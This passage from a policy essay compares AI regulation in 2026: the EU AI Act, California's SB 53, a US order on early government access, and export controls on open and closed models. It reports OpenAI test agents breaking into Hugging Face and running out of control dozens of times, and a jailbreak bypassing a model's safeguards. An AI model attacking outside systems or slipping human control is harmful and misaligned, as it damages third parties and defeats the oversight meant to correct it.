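The Code of Practice turns these general duties into a procedure. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance, while other companies need another way. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time it goes on the market, that gives their test results and explains why they consider the risk acceptable. The public may see only a summary, and only if publishing it helps manage the risk. The European public may therefore get less information than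 the Californian public, even though European officials get more than Californian officials.

A European provider can also break the law by having inadequate safeguards, because the AI Act's duty to mitigate risk does not depend on what the company promised. The company first judges what is acceptable, but the Commission can disagree. California's SB 53 instead penalizes missing documents, unreported incidents, false statements and broken promises, so a developer that described poor safeguards honestly and applied them as described would face little risk of penalties under it.

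Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to act on that disagreement. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover (about 11 days' revenue) or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a provider can still release a model without waiting for the Commission's consent.

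### Following a weak framework faithfully

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises may discourage them from making precise ones. Suppose one developer promises to withhold any model that doubles novices' success rate at a dangerous laboratory task, and another promises to "take appropriate measures" if a model seems risky. An outsider could catch the first developer breaking its promise but could hardly ever prove that the second had. The requirement to describe thresholds limits this problem, since an empty framework might not comply, but a developer can still choose a very high one.

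One public accusation under SB 53 concerned a promise that was unusually easy to check. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework in which it promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. In September the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) found no such tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

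OpenAI had assessed the models under a different policy, its Preparedness Framework, and gave Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. But according to the Midas Project, that policy includes no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI told the reporters that it was confident it had complied and that the May document explains how its practices meet regulatory requirements.

Disclosure worked here in that a small organisation with no special access could compare OpenAI's promise with its published results. It would have had much less to compare if OpenAI had not promised tiers. Even if a court agreed with all three allegations, the penalties would total at most $3 million. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, pointed out that companies choose the rules and the law only requires them to follow those rules.

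Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had predicted that enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, because the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. It also quotes Newsom's own verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say the approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. That overstates SB 53, which gives officials no right to test a model and no duty to check whether a company follows its framework.

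### Whether anyone can act on a disclosure

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved around 700 AI agents, according to California's later complaint. It was among the most alarming AI incidents to date, but the state found that it fell below the reporting threshold in SB 53, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The public knows about the incident because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

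The result follows from SB 53's definitions, which mostly cover events that have already caused severe harm. The intruders gained access to five customer datasets, which is serious, but nobody was hurt and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. A law meant to generate evidence should prioritize events like this one. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because near misses are more common than crashes and often have the same causes.

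OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the company wants the law to require developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI would define these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

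The state eventually acted, but mostly under older laws. On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes claims under the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta is seeking court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The orders could matter far more than the money, but SB 53's enforcement section provides only for fines.

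California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, while publicly disclosing 27 incidents. If so, voluntary disclosure left out roughly two-thirds of the incidents, which came to light only through an investigation. The allegation has not been tested in court. According to an OpenAI spokesperson in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the suit singles the company out for a problem every major lab has identified, and OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack.

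Bonta also argues that OpenAI's public assurances about safety were deceptive. Published commitments can therefore have legal consequences beyond SB 53's small fines, which helps the case for disclosure. The legal risk may also make companies more careful about what they commit to.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders of disclosure can accept most of this, because they present disclosure as a first stage. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that California should go beyond SB 53, and that it needs better evaluators and fuller reporting of serious incidents. SB 53 itself requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year from 2027.

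They can also point out that a release gate would have come too late for the attack on Hugging Face. A legislature that had spent 2025 designing one might have paid less attention to what happens inside companies. California found a specific gap within eight months of its law taking effect, and the developer involved proposed a way to fill it. Other states are trying variations, including an oversight office in New York and required audits in Illinois, and a future federal law could copy whichever works best.

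This is a good answer to the complaint that the penalties are low or the definitions too narrow, since a legislature can change both. It is a weaker answer to the lack of verification. If a company's summary is misleading and nobody can check it, the law produces bad evidence, and later rules based on that evidence could be bad too. The "evidence dilemma" is a reason to delay choosing the tests, but not to delay letting officials see the full results, which would help them choose better tests.

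The argument for learning from experience is weakest for open-weight models, because even a recall ordered by the Commission can't retrieve copies that people have downloaded. SB 53 nevertheless lets a developer publish the risk report and the weights together. Requiring the report 30 days earlier would still leave the release decision to the developer, but it would give outsiders time to find a mistake while the developer could still correct it.

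## The case for early government access, and its use in the United States in 2026

Outsiders would learn more from a month with a model than from a month with a report about it. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to give the US government up to 30 days with models that are unusually good at hacking, before other organisations get them. Before that process was ready, the administration had already forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and got OpenAI to limit a launch. The case for early access is good, but these interventions gave its critics plenty to object to.

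### What security agencies know

A developer can find out what its model does, but uplift also depends on what attackers could do without the model, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret. Suppose a model can break into a controller that many water plants use. The developer's testers can confirm that the attack works, but they probably can't find out whether a foreign intelligence service already has it or how many plants still run the vulnerable version, both of which a security agency might know.

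Bringing the model to the agency is easier than sending the agency's secrets to the company. Keeping the test secret is also useful, because a published benchmark would show attackers which abilities worry officials most and would let a developer train its model to score just below the threshold.

Early access also gives defenders time to prepare. Officials can use the model to look for flaws in government networks, warn affected software companies and get patches out before attackers have the same tool. In the earlier calculation, this preparation raises m, the share of harm that a response averts, while a time limit reduces the harm from delay. Someone who opposes giving officials a veto could still accept a short, fixed head start. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a neutral briefing for Congress, also says that a review window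 may help agencies find weaknesses and routes to abuse earlier.

Thirty days is short, though, compared with the 135 days that Anthropic can give maintainers to fix a flaw. The administration cut the period from 90 days in an earlier draft of the order, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

The National Security Agency (NSA) knows more about cyberattacks than any other US agency, but it also breaks into foreign networks. A month of early access to a model that finds unknown flaws would help it spy as well as defend, and it might be tempted to keep some of the flaws secret. The order allows for restrictions on how the government uses a model but doesn't specify any. The Congressional Research Service also says that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

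### How a model becomes "covered"

The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary process through which developers can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model". Agencies measure the model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark. The director of the NSA then decides whether the model reaches the threshold, after consulting officials including the national cyber director and the head of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that this gives the final decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

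The developer of a covered model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order also sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. It directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

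The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to the trusted partners, though people often describe them as a wait before public release. The order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners can have a model to themselves. Just Security's essay *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* warns that the government and a developer could agree to restrict a model to these partners indefinitely.

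The order gives officials no power to stop a release, whatever they find. Under Section 3(c), it can't be read as authorizing any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Another clause provides that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model can't rely on the order to challenge the decision.

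The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

### Export controls on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. On 12 June, the government directed Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The directive relied on export controls, which restrict who may receive sensitive technology. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

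According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter contained no details of the government's concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the concern to a report by researchers at Amazon. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards, and the model identified several software flaws and wrote code demonstrating an exploit for one of them.

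Anthropic thought this was weak evidence of danger. It found that many less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the bypass barely helped an attacker. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the detailed account of the evidence comes from Anthropic itself. It also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

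Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flags harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the directive. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic's published list of commitments includes earlier government access to models and their safeguards, computing power for government tests, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, which are ways around those safeguards.

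Officials already had early access to Fable. In the weeks before launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers worked with Anthropic to attack its safeguards, for thousands of hours in total. That did not prevent the model's sudden withdrawal three days after launch. Officials and the company lacked an agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has since started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak by how much capability it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily someone could discover it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would get a low score for added capability.

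### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a small set of government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. An unnamed source told Axios that the reason for the request was the model's "Mythos-like" capability, and that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wanted to be sure all relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model.

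OpenAI began the limited preview the next day. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) described the company's partners as organisations "whose participation has been shared with the government", which makes the government's role sound passive. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to a memo that The Decoder quotes from reporting by The Information.

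OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, did not reach the "Critical" threshold for cyber risk in the company's safety framework. The model found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but did not produce a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI acknowledged that such thresholds can't cover every way people might use a model, and planned to release the model in phases. Officials may have known something that justified more caution than the company's tests did, but outsiders can't tell without a published standard.

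OpenAI complied, but said it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users who need them, including cyber defenders. The administration approved a broad launch by 8 July, and Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported the release on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. That delay is modest for one model, but it would be much more disruptive if every developer had to plan launches without knowing whether they would be delayed, or for how long.

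### A framework that nobody outside can read

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but it would not say what the framework contained or who had seen it, Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others the next day but had no plans to publish it. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the things the public did not know.

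Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the meetings, reports that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but that "state of the art" has no clear definition. Excluding open models is a strange choice if the aim is to give defenders a head start, since nobody can reverse an open release. The government may have reasoned that Chinese developers of open models would never volunteer, but it could still have asked American ones.

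The case for secrecy applies to the benchmark but hardly to the rules for choosing trusted partners or the length of each stage. Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry still did not know who would get early access to the most powerful models. A bank that wants to use such a model to defend itself has no published standard to meet. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the engineering professor Mingyan Liu proposes two changes, neither of which would require publishing the benchmark. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what they do. Federally funded research centres could also check the NSA's standards, because the same director now sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

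The administration also tried to control which other governments could test American models. In September it asked developers to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until US officials had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gives the reason as "because they're American companies". Officials may have wanted to check first for abilities they would rather not share. But the institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards, and a second team can catch what the first one misses. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) relayed an 11 October Telegraph report that the administration had dropped the request. If the report is right, the restriction lasted only a few weeks. Even so, British officials discovered that a third party could interrupt their access with a request to the developers.

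### Licensing without a licensing law

Critics from different political camps describe the result in almost the same terms. On 26 June, a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, argued that the order had in practice set up involuntary licensing. The foundation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) adds that nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements for approval. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step does. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the arrangement an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks to Politico quoted by PYMNTS.

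A licensing law would normally specify what a company has to show, who decides, the deadline for a decision and how to appeal. Anthropic and OpenAI had none of this in June. OpenAI could in theory have refused the government's request, but the request came less than two weeks after the government had switched off a competitor's best models. The Center for American Progress calls the export controls an implicit threat to every later model, and it is hard to see how OpenAI could have ignored that threat.

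A more serious worry is that officials who control access to models could demand favors in return. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration secretly making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic one, or a president holding back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. Before Trump signed the order, the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, similarly warned against holding models "hostage for political concessions". The order would not expose such a bargain, because it does not require the list of partners or the reasons for choosing them to be made public.

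No such bargain has come to light. The best evidence of unequal treatment is that Anthropic got a binding directive and OpenAI got a request, at a time when the administration was also fighting Anthropic in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk. But this difference could have an innocent explanation, because Anthropic's model was already public when officials learned of the bypass, while OpenAI had shown them its model in advance. The two companies also waited similar periods, 19 days and 13 days. The Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might legitimately have restricted Anthropic's models. It argues that the public cannot tell a legitimate restriction from a corrupt one, and the events of June support that argument.

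A discretionary system could be abused without any threats. The Just Security essay argues that the leading developers may like such a system because they can use their good access to the White House to keep smaller competitors out. It cites the law firm A&O Shearman, which advised companies to approach agencies early and position themselves to become trusted partners. That advice is sensible when there are no criteria, but such a system rewards companies for having connections in Washington.

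### The administration's defence

The simplest reply is that the order is voluntary. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, called it a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry". Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also described its own case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. Scrapping the order would also leave the most coercive tool in place, because the government stopped Anthropic with export controls, a power it already had. These points defend the order fairly well, but they do not defend the way the administration combined it with export controls.

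Another reply is that the threat was real. Britain's AI Security Institute had confirmed in April that Mythos Preview was skilled at hacking, and a government that waited for Congress might have waited until after an attack. That justifies having some power to act quickly, but it does not show that the directive of 12 June was a good use of such a power. Officials might have had classified reasons that they could not give Anthropic, and the case for involving security agencies depends on the agencies having such knowledge. But secrecy would also hide a mistake. Anthropic says the government lifted the controls after the company had dealt with one narrow technique, which fits a limited concern better than a grave one.

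Defenders can also treat the order as a foundation for mandatory oversight. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a workable mandatory system would need a government benchmark able to show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Congress could keep the benchmark and add deadlines, published criteria and a right of appeal. Free-market critics fear that expansion. In *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute credits the order for rejecting licensing but sees hints in it of a growing government role.

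### What Congress could change

Congress had several proposals to consider. The Congressional Research Service lists a 2025 bill, H.R. 6356, that would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment, and a discussion draft covering transparency, assessment and security testing of frontier models. By August, members had also introduced the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which the Center for American Progress describes as early attempts to address some of the problems of restricting models.

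The proposals to restrict models differ most over whether the government must persuade a judge before it acts. The Center for American Progress would let the executive branch decide, but only temporarily. The government would have to disclose what it had done, the developer could go to court, and Congress might be able to override the restriction. These limits would apply whatever legal authority the government used, including export controls, and would extend to open-weight models.

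Anthropic has argued since June that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent statutory process. Its draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would let the government block a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

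Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have had to bring Amazon's report to a judge before Fable 5 went offline on 12 June. If weaker models really could do the same things, the government would probably have lost, and customers would have kept their access. Under the temporary power, Fable 5 could still have gone offline that day, but Anthropic would have had the government's reasons and could have challenged them. A judge could hear classified evidence in private.

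The standard in Anthropic's draft looks much too strict for a decision before release. Nobody has yet attacked anyone with an unreleased model, so the government could seldom show that a catastrophe was imminent. In the earlier calculation, a 2% chance of a dangerous capability was enough to make an assessment worthwhile, but a court would hardly call that an imminent risk. A temporary power that expires unless the government produces evidence handles this uncertainty better. If the power didn't expire, a developer could win its case months later, when its model was already out of date.

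## The case against making release wait on an assessment

Many opponents of requiring an assessment before release doubt that blocking a model would do any good. They argue that dangerous capabilities spread anyway, that the harm a model does depends on its users, that the requirement would shield the largest companies from competition, and that defenders need open models. Some lawyers add that applying the requirement to published weights might violate the US Constitution.

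Few of these opponents object to testing models. Most of their arguments are against requiring developers to wait for official approval before release. Only the argument about users casts doubt on assessment itself.

### Capabilities spread, so defence matters more

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* why restricting a capability gets harder every year. The most advanced models keep getting more expensive to train, so few companies can build them, but the cost of matching any given model falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. A government worried about novices hacking the power grid has to restrict every model that could help them, and the number of such models keeps growing. Toner compares this to a world in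 which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch only the enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

She proposes instead to use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability. During that time a government knows what attackers will soon be able to do. It could help power companies rework their security, get the newest models into defensive software, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment.

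Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They want governments to build resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They reject "nonproliferation", which includes licences for powerful models and bans on open weights. If someone steals a model's weights or finds a cheaper way to train one, such restrictions fail suddenly, and a country that relied on them will have neglected its other defences. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), from the same institute, offers a precedent. Fuzzers, programs that hunt for flaws by feeding software huge numbers of odd inputs, have outperformed people at this for years. Anyone can download them, and they became a standard tool of defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that earlier changes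 were more disruptive, and that 15-year-olds took down major shopping sites.

But defenders need time, and making release wait on an assessment is one way to give it to them. Toner welcomes keeping frontier models private for a while, and would accept limited restrictions that delay the spread of a capability. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing when Trump's executive order was still a rumour, considered voluntary evaluations before deployment a fairly mild intervention that could help defenders prepare.

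The amount of time may be small. Lawfare reported in July that Britain's AI Security Institute put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier. If a 30-day wait held everyone back equally, it would lengthen that gap by a seventh to a quarter. It might not hold back the followers at all, since a Chinese developer can keep training while an American one waits. But followers may also learn from the leaders' released models. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that Z.ai, the Chinese company formerly called Zhipu, may have trained its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on the outputs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and the claim is unproven. If it is right, delaying an American release also delays developers who train on that model's outputs.

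Kapoor and Narayanan say that building resilience takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and that the US government is not good at this. This admission weakens their case, because a country that refuses to make release wait on an assessment and then fails to pay for better hospital security has neither protection. The two policies also don't compete much for money, since developers and their customers bear most of the cost of waiting, while much of the spending on resilience would be public.

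Adaptation may also be the wrong response to some dangers. Toner limits her argument to misuse by people and is much less hopeful about adapting to AI systems that escape human control. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that nobody knows whether the risk is above zero. Someone who agrees will see little that requiring an assessment before release can do better than resilience, but someone more worried about misalignment may want the requirement even if it doesn't stop any hackers.

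### Harm depends on the user

In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can judge most models safe without knowing how people will use them. They use phishing as an example. A phishing email is an ordinary email with a harmful link or attachment, and the model that writes the text never sees what the attachment contains. To stop a model from helping with phishing, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails. Email scanners and lists of malicious websites are better defences, and they work whether a person or a model wrote the email. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a certificate of safety from a regulator or the developer is worth little.

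An assessor can still ask how much a release adds to existing risk (its marginal risk). Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a framework for this in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), but found too little research to measure the marginal risk of open models properly. Narayanan and Kapoor say the framework showed a low marginal risk for automated bug-finding and a substantial one for fake intimate images. The judgement about bug-finding came two years before Claude Mythos Preview.

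OpenAI made a similar comparison before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. The retrained model still did worse overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold, and it added only slightly to what other open models could do in biology. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

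Marginal risk can mislead because its baseline moves. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts two baselines for judging a new model, a world without modern AI and the most dangerous models already available. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of some catastrophe was 1% before AI, and that each of ten successive models adds 0.3 percentage points. Every developer can truthfully report a small increase over the previous model, but the chance reaches 4% by the tenth. Comparing the tenth model with the world before AI would show that the risk had quadrupled.

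Competition makes this worse. Some companies' safety frameworks let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns that a company can easily misjudge its competitor's model, and that one company weakening its safeguards could lead many others to do the same at once. Marginal risk is a sensible measure of what one release changes, but a government can't use it to decide how much total risk to accept.

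The argument from context is also more convincing for emails than for exploits. Many people can write a persuasive email, but few could turn a browser flaw into a working attack before models could, and a test can show whether a model has that ability. Assessors can take context into account for a closed model, because its developer chooses the users and the filters, but the developer of an open-weight model can't know the context. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, therefore calls for more cautious triggers before an open release.

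Narayanan and Kapoor still want models to be tested. They think testers should stop asking whether a model can be misused, since the answer is always yes, and should instead look for early warning of what attackers will be able to do. They prefer outside testers because a developer has little reason to discover a danger that it can't fix. Their position is close to the case for independent assessment, except that the assessors would not have the power to block a release.

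### Approval could protect the largest developers

If an assessment and the resulting delay cost $10 million, a company with $500 million in revenue loses 2% of it, while a company with $20 million loses half. Requiring assessments before release could therefore increase the concentration that prompted the requirement. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would also make society less secure, because when many products rely on one model, a flaw in that model exposes them all. They compare this to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

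Some critics suspect that the leading developers want this. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a column published by DeepLearning.AI, claims that a meaningful fraction of AI safety work now aims to win favourable regulation by stoking fear. The headline of Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (July 2026) accused Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* reported that 77 companies and organisations had signed a letter asking Washington to avoid broad or premature restrictions on open weights. According to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. He may be right about investment, but OpenAI would also gain if its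 free competitors disappeared.

Cost alone is a weak objection to assessing frontier models before release. A company that can afford to train one can usually afford to test it, and a law can exempt smaller developers, as California's law exempts them from its heavier duties. Openness doesn't guarantee competition, because technology giants can also use it to entrench their power (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026).

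The gatekeeping objection is harder to answer. Officials might abuse their discretion, and the approval criteria could also exclude some developers. Suppose a regulator approves only models whose developers can filter requests and withdraw access. Open-weight developers can't meet that condition however much they spend, so the rule would in effect ban open frontier models. Legislators who want to allow such models have to decide what evidence of safety an open developer could realistically offer. The test by Wallace and colleagues is a good candidate, because it measured what the model could do with its safeguards removed.

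### Do open models help defenders more than attackers?

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluated GLM-5.2, calls this overstated, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. He says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" and that attackers move faster than defenders. A hospital, for example, can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

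SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark. An attacker would prefer the model that never refuses, but so might a security team responding to an attack with no time to apply for special access. Tse and colleagues add that defenders can adapt an open model and run it on their own infrastructure, which speeds up their response and makes them less dependent on a few providers.

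Delangue is right that a defence can spread widely once it becomes a patch or a shared tool, but it only protects organisations that install it. Hugging Face has staff who can use a new model during an attack, and most hospitals don't. His example is good evidence that defenders need capable models that won't refuse their requests, but it doesn't show that attackers have to get those models at the same time. Programmes like Project Glasswing can give selected defenders a head start, though they leave out everyone else. Papadatos therefore has the better argument while a capability is new and rare, but Delangue's is stronger once attackers can get it elsewhere.

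In August, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. It evaluated the model with vetted security partners and then released the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The episode shows that a developer can assess an open model first and still publish it, although two weeks is far too short for most software maintainers to fix the flaws in their software, and no outside body had to approve the release.

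### Is publishing weights protected speech?

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to licences on principle. They think a liberal state should not justify limits on freedom with beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In the United States this objection could have legal force, because the First Amendment protects speech and publishing a model's weights might count as speech.

The most relevant precedent is Daniel Bernstein's case. In the 1990s he wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the government told him he needed an arms export licence. A district court agreed with him that software could be speech. But *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) says that the appeals court did not extend this to object code, which gives instructions to a machine, and that the case is not binding precedent.

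*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that weights are mostly instructions for machines, whereas people use source code to express ideas to each other. Another Lawfare essay argues that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a strong claim to be "pure speech". If courts accept that, restrictions would face strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and would build First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless.

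### Licensing designs that might survive

A prior restraint stops speech before publication instead of punishing it afterwards. Mark and Scher distinguish "classic" prior restraints from "administrative" ones. Courts presume that a classic restraint is unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. An administrative restraint can be lawful if the procedure protects the applicant. Mark and Scher think a scheme to classify AI research would face the classic test, but they expect courts to treat a licence for releasing models as an administrative restraint. Both favour restricting dangerous AI, so an opponent might rate the licence's chances in court lower.

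The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. It required the censor to decide quickly and then go to court to justify a ban, and it required the court to rule promptly. An AI law could follow this pattern by naming the capabilities that justify a refusal, setting a deadline after which the developer may publish, and making the government defend any refusal before a judge, as Anthropic's draft bill would. If weights are speech, a system with secret criteria and no deadline would be much harder to defend. The speech argument applies most naturally to open weights.

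A law that requires only assessment and disclosure avoids prior restraint, because the developer doesn't need permission to publish, but it might still compel speech. According to an essay on disclosure in Lawfare, courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that compel specific statements, though they use a milder test for commercial speech. A duty to report test results is probably easier to defend than a duty to express an opinion about a model's dangers.

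Even if weights aren't speech, a regulator needs the legal power to issue licences. Under the major questions doctrine, a federal agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political significance. Mark and Scher conclude that a licensing system would need a new statute. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) also thinks recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open weights.

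The directive against Anthropic in June relied on older export law. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but objects that the administration used export controls for something they were not designed to do. Export law is also a poor fit for open models, though Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that it can still work, but only at certain chokepoints.

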